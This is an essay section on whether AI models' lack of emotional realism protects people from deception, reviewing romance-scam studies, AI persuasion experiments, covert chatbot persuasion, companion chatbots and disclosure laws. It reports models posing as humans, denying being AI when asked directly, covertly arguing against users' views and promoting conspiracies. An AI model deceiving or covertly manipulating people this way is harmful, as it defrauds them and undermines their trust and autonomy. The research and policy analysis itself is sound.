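The objection is largely right about style. Hasan and colleagues trained all seven of their models in 48.5 hours of processor time, and TRACER's second stage took about 12 hours on eight processors. If the technology had a basic limit on style, models this small would not have come as close to real customers as they did. The large differences between base models and assistants also show that developers' choices matter.

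It is unclear whether the gap in emotional timing and responsiveness comes from developers' decisions or from technical limits. No system has yet matched people on these over long personal conversations, but few researchers have trained a model to do so. The obstacle could also be a lack of data, because the right conversations may be private.

Comparing base models with assistants from the same generation would help identify the cause of the gap. Researchers could have both play the help-seeker in real support conversations, keeping the real supporter's messages, and measure how much each of those messages changes the help-seeker's next emotion. If the base models matched people and the assistants did not, assistant training would be the cause. If both fell short, the training data or the technology would be more likely explanations.

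Researchers could separate those two explanations by training models of several sizes on increasing amounts of real emotional conversation and testing them with new people in new settings. If responsiveness kept approaching the human level, the gap would be due to too little data and effort. If it leveled off well below that, even in large models with plenty of suitable data, that would be the best evidence for a limit of current methods.

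## What the gap means for deception

Whatever its cause, the gap protects people only if deceiving them requires the qualities that models lack. That depends on the role the model plays. It can pose as a stranger or as someone the victim knows. It can also be identified as a machine and still lead people to believe that it cares about them.

### A machine posing as a stranger

An interrogator in a Turing test knows that one witness is a machine and looks for it, but someone who gets a friendly message from a stranger usually has no such warning. In UC San Diego's statement, Jones says people should be much less confident that a stranger online is human. Bergen adds that plenty of people would like to use bots to obtain social security numbers, win votes or sell products.

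*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest controlled study of fraud. It concerns romance-baiting, in which a fraudster befriends or courts someone by text for weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. The researchers interviewed five victims and 145 scam-industry insiders, most of them trafficked low-level workers. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff made first contact with victims or built their trust, work done almost entirely by typing messages. Insiders said that scam organisations were already using language models.

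The researchers then told 22 participants, mostly from a university, that they would spend a week texting with two people, but one was a program built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners had similar invented characters and the same instructions. Participants had to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, then filled in standard questionnaires about trust. They trusted the program more than the person overall (p = 0.007), and the difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004). They also sent the program most of their messages.

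On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The machine persuaded about ten of the 22 participants (46 per cent) and the person about four (18 per cent). This result on compliance is weaker than the result on trust, because chance and the choice of apps may have contributed to the difference. Everyone received both requests, so the comparison depends on how many people agreed to only one. If all four who installed the person's app also installed the machine's, six agreed only to the machine's request, and chance would produce a split that uneven about 3 per cent of the time. If no one installed both, the split was ten to four, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven 18 per cent of the time. The machine recommended a productivity app and the person a puzzle game, so some participants may simply have preferred the productivity app.

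The machine's behaviour was not especially realistic. It once forgot a participant's name and once introduced itself again by accident, and participants accepted its excuses. One participant briefly suspected they were talking to an AI because the answers were so nice and caring, but believed the machine's explanation that it was typing between work projects. Others praised the same quality, and one described the machine as a very good listener who "made me feel heard and understood".

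When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more obvious than they were. Hindsight bias might explain why participants felt they had known all along, but it doesn't explain why they were right. If all 22 had guessed at random, the chance of at least 20 being right would have been less than one in ten thousand. The conversations evidently contained signs of a machine that participants could recognise, but they didn't act on those signs until the researchers told them that one partner had been an AI.

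The study has limits. The human partners were not professional fraudsters, a week is much shorter than most of these scams, and installing an app is a much smaller request than handing over savings. Participants also had to keep chatting, whereas many real targets would never have answered. But the results give little reason to think that a model's lack of emotional realism protects people from a deceptive stranger. These fraudsters want to seem attentive and warm, and assistants are already trained to be both.

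Even a gap that most people notice may not reduce the number of victims much. If a fraudster contacts N people, a share d of them notice something wrong, and a share c of the rest comply, then

victims = N × (1 − d) × c

If the share of people who detect the deception rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the number of victims falls to a fifth of what it was, but a fraudster can make up the difference by contacting five times as many people. Human labour used to limit how many people a fraudster could contact. Automated conversations are much cheaper, and people who notice something wrong early cost the fraudster almost nothing.

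Software does not yet make up for the limits of human judgement. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial content filters on 250 romance-baiting dialogues, and none were detected. The best of the filters caught almost 98 per cent of tax scams, which contain threats and demands, but the early stages of a romance scam look like ordinary friendly chat. However, GPT-4.1 wrote all the test dialogues, so they may have been friendlier than real ones.

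### Persuading people without seeming human

A persuader may need even less realism than a fraudster. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with an unrelated chat, and how much further the AI moved it.

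| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics and received about eight hours' pay to research them. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

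The most relevant result for emotional realism comes from a version of the AI that the researchers slowed to a debater's pace. The ordinary version wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the slowed version wrote about 55 words after a minute and a half. Participants rated the slowed version 7.5 points more human-like, but it moved their opinions 4.2 points less than the ordinary version and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

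The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. The ordinary version made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation between group averages, so it doesn't prove that each extra claim persuades, but slowing the AI down reduced both the number of claims and the persuasive effect. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

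People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the partner had made things up (r = 0.05). In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models changed beliefs substantially in both directions. Instructing the models to state only accurate information greatly weakened their case for the conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to make that case at all. The protection came from limits on what the models would argue, not from how human they seemed.

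Large effects in an experiment may not carry over to politics. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on a new donation was detectable after about four and a half months. Participants had also been paid to take part in the conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes.

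In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a more natural setting. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified one and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

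The smaller effect may be no effect. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,053 people, and a simple comparison of two group averages has a standard error of

√(1/1053 + 1/1053) ≈ 0.044 standard deviations

which is larger than the effect itself. (Measuring opinions beforehand makes the estimate more precise.) The experiment shows that covert persuasion by an everyday assistant is weak, at least on one policy. It doesn't show that secrecy is what makes it weak, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, while the open one could talk about nothing else.

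Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power of AI seen in experiments has not appeared in the real world, although every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. This is not conclusive, because a successful covert campaign might leave little evidence. But holding people's attention for fifteen minutes is hard for humans and machines alike, and that may protect voters more than any flaw in the simulation.

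### A machine posing as someone the victim knows

A lack of emotional realism should matter most when the victim can compare the machine with a real person they know. The tenant's friend knows how the tenant behaves when she is frightened, whether she makes jokes or goes quiet, and how long she stays upset. If the tenant seemed to cheer up too fast, her friend might wonder what was wrong, whereas the same behavior from a stranger would just seem odd.

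The evidence for this protection is weak. In the Personal Imitation Game, most friends did not suspect an AI, although they had no reason to hurry. A fraudster who pretends to be a relative in trouble can keep the exchange short and blame any strange behaviour on the emergency. If his supposed daughter sounds flat, repeats herself or ignores a question, a father may think she is in shock.

A cloned voice makes the comparison harder still, since listeners often accept a clone as the real speaker. People normally identify a caller by voice, and a scammer can type or speak the words for the clone, so the fraud may not need a model that can hold a conversation. There seems to be no controlled experiment on this kind of fraud comparable to the week-long romance study, and ethics committees would have good reason to refuse one that frightened people about their relatives.

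The gap could offer more protection over a longer exchange. To keep up an impersonation for weeks, a model would have to remember shared events, react to new ones as the person would and seem to be in a bad mood at plausible times. Models are weakest at this kind of responsiveness. But the victim can also use a check that works equally well against a perfect imitation, such as hanging up and calling the relative's usual number.

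### A machine that nobody mistakes for a person

In May 2026 the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins published two essays about his conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which he knew was a machine. In *When Dawkins met Claude* (Dawkins, 2026), he proposes a graded version of the Turing test, in which the longer and more searching the interrogation a machine passes, the more strongly we should believe it is conscious. Claude had written him sonnets in the styles of several poets about the Forth Bridge, the subject of a question in Turing's paper. He asks what more a machine could do to convince a sceptic.

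Dawkins also showed Claude a novel he was writing, and its response moved him to tell it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" He named his copy Claudia. He wrote that he treated it exactly as he would a very intelligent friend and kept any doubts about its consciousness to himself for fear of hurting its feelings. For the second essay, according to Futurism's *Claude of the Gaps*, he had Claudia exchange letters with another copy, Claudius, and described himself as a passive postman. Futurism objects that he had set up the whole exchange and that the letters still flattered him.

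In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, the science writer James Gleick treats the case as an example of the ELIZA effect, the tendency to see a mind behind a program's words. Gleick recalls that Weizenbaum's secretary knew how ELIZA worked but still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. He also points out that companies charge monthly fees for chatbots that they advertise as friends and lovers. In *Dawkins*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) says that the chatbot isn't conscious and is "just all talk".

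The mathematician Olle Häggström partly defends Dawkins in *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay*. He concedes that Turing did not offer his game as a test of consciousness, but points out that nobody can observe another person's consciousness either. We infer it from behaviour and from a likeness to ourselves, and there is no accepted theory of how much likeness is enough. He therefore finds Dawkins's uncertainty more reasonable than the critics' confidence that Claude feels nothing. He still worries that people will be drawn into frictionless relationships that may be fake.

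The argument from conversation is weaker than Dawkins suggests. A model trained on human writing would produce moving responses to a novel whether or not it felt anything, so those responses are poor evidence for either view. A longer conversation only adds more evidence of the same kind. Dawkins's conversation was also not a Turing test, because he never had to choose between Claude and a hidden person.

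It is also unclear who deceived whom. When Dawkins asked what it was like to be Claude, the model replied that it did not know whether it had an inner life, then said that the conversation had felt "genuinely engaging". This answer made no clear claim to consciousness, although Gleick's subtitle describes the chatbot as lying. Dawkins gave more weight to the language of feeling than to the explicit doubt.

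### Pretend empathy and real comfort

Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has long studied people's relationships with computers, argues that a program deceives whenever it says "I" (quoted in Cooperman, 2026, a review of her book *Artificial Intimacy*). She calls what chatbots offer "pretend empathy" and warns on her website that people are beginning to think it is "empathy enough". On this view, telling users that they are talking to a machine doesn't solve the problem, because they already know that and still gradually lower their idea of what empathy is.

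She also objects that chatbots are too easy to talk to. In Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023), she reports that people like chatbot friends because the chatbots cause no friction and never leave. In her book, she describes chatbots as following a rule to neutralise negative feelings and soothe anxiety. She argues that people who get used to this become less able to handle the demands of a real friend, and that children may never learn how.

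Making companions more emotionally realistic, so that they sulked, misunderstood and disagreed as often as friends do, would answer the complaint that they are too smooth but worsen the complaint that they pretend. A companion with an openly mechanical manner would avoid both complaints, but fewer people might want to talk to it.

The psychologist Paul Bloom sides with people who want artificial empathy. In *AI is about to solve loneliness. That's a problem* (2025), he wonders whether his colleagues' blanket rejection of it shows a lack of empathy for those who could benefit most. Loneliness is painful and, when severe, bad for health, and someone with nobody to call doesn't have the option of talking to a good friend instead of a chatbot.

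There is some evidence that chatbots can comfort people. Participants in Kleinert and colleagues' study felt closer to their partner as the exchange went on, even when told that the partner was an AI. If a frightened tenant sleeps better after talking to a chatbot, her relief is real whether or not the chatbot felt anything, and nobody has tricked her if she knew it was a chatbot. Comforting her also doesn't require a human-like emotional trajectory, because she isn't asking the chatbot to be frightened with her.

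Evidence of short-term relief doesn't address Turkle's concern about what happens over years. But much of her own evidence is interviews and individual cases. She writes that the chatbots designed for empathy did the most harm "in case after case", for example by overlooking paranoia. Cases can show that such harm happens, but not how often, or how many people the same chatbots helped. A fair test would assign lonely people to use a companion, an ordinary assistant or neither, and track their friendships as well as their mood over a long time.

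### Whether developers should close the gap

The people who most need realistic simulations are not trying to deceive anyone. A trainee counsellor who practises on simulated patients that recover on schedule will be badly prepared for a real patient who doesn't. Simulated people who are too agreeable can mislead companies and social scientists in similar ways. In all these settings, the user knows the person is simulated, and the simulation is useful only if it behaves like a real person.

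One objection to such systems is that they could also be used to deceive people. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 2023 that the law should forbid making "counterfeit people", as it forbids counterfeit money. Widespread counterfeiting destroys confidence in a currency, and Dennett feared that convincing fake people would destroy trust between real ones in the same way. His comparison is strongest for machines passed off as people, and weaker for a simulated patient in a training program, whose users know it is artificial.

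Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI would want more than a stamp. In 2025 he warned against building "seemingly conscious AI", meaning systems that show all the outward signs of consciousness, such as memories, an emotional personality and claims about their own experience. He expects many people to believe these systems are conscious, become attached to them and campaign for their rights, whether or not the belief is true. The worry is plausible, since Dawkins came to believe that the system he was talking to was conscious even though he knew it was an AI. But if such systems could in fact be conscious, a rule that they must never seem so would hide the evidence.

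Keeping simulations unrealistic would do little to stop fraud by strangers. The romance study didn't depend on any advance in emotional realism, and fraudsters would rather avoid the qualities that simulated customers lack, such as impatience and loss of interest. Greater realism poses more risk in impersonations of a particular person and in companions that people use every day. This suggests restricting those uses more tightly than research on realism in general. Developers could limit simulated patients to the training programs they were built for, require consent before anyone builds a copy of a real person, and give companions a manner that doesn't suggest they have a human life.

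Such limits are hard to enforce once a model is public. TRACER's convincing simulated customer, for example, needed only a small model and modest computing power. Others could repeat that work with their own conversations. A responsible developer's choice therefore mostly affects what its own products do, and only slightly affects what criminals will be able to do.

### What disclosure rules require

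The European Union's main rule is Article 50 of its AI Act. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. Exceptions cover cases where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and systems that the law authorises for detecting crime. Under the Act's timetable, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 50 also requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial.

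California's rules are narrower. A 2018 law made it illegal to use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to get them to buy something or to influence their vote. Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots. If a reasonable user could mistake one for a human, the operator must state clearly that it is an AI. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours during a long conversation that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The law excludes bots used only for customer service.

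China has targeted emotional dependence more directly. Its draft rules on human-like interactive services, which the Cyberspace Administration released for comment in December 2025, required providers to tell users prominently that they were talking to an AI. The draft also called for further reminders when a user showed signs of excessive dependence, and for a prompt to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

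All three sets of rules correct a false belief about identity. They can stop a legitimate company from passing off its sales agent as a person, and they give authorities a basis for punishing one that tries. A criminal already committing fraud will not add a label. In Gressel and colleagues' tests, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic playing the study's character never admitted to being an AI, even when asked directly. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but even if newer ones do admit it, a fraudster could use an open model that anyone can modify. Labels might even help the fraudster, because people used to seeing them may assume that an unlabelled stranger is human.

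Labeling an argument as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive either. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. Telling them that an AI had written a message didn't change its effect, although most of them believed the label.

In a conversation, disclosing that the partner is an AI may even make it more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model always argued against the participant's view, but some participants thought their partner was a person. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many saw no point in trying to persuade something that could not hold an opinion.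 This is consistent with the result for written messages, since their readers have nobody to argue with, whether the writer is a person or an AI. But most people care little about when to exercise, and they might defend a political belief against an AI more stubbornly.

Telling users that a system is an AI also doesn't tell them its purpose. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, users of the covert chatbot knew it was a chatbot but didn't know it had been set up to change their minds. A rule against that would have to require companies to reveal whose interests a system serves, which is harder to fit into a label than "I am an AI". Teaching people what to expect may also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a benefit from a small amount of such teaching.
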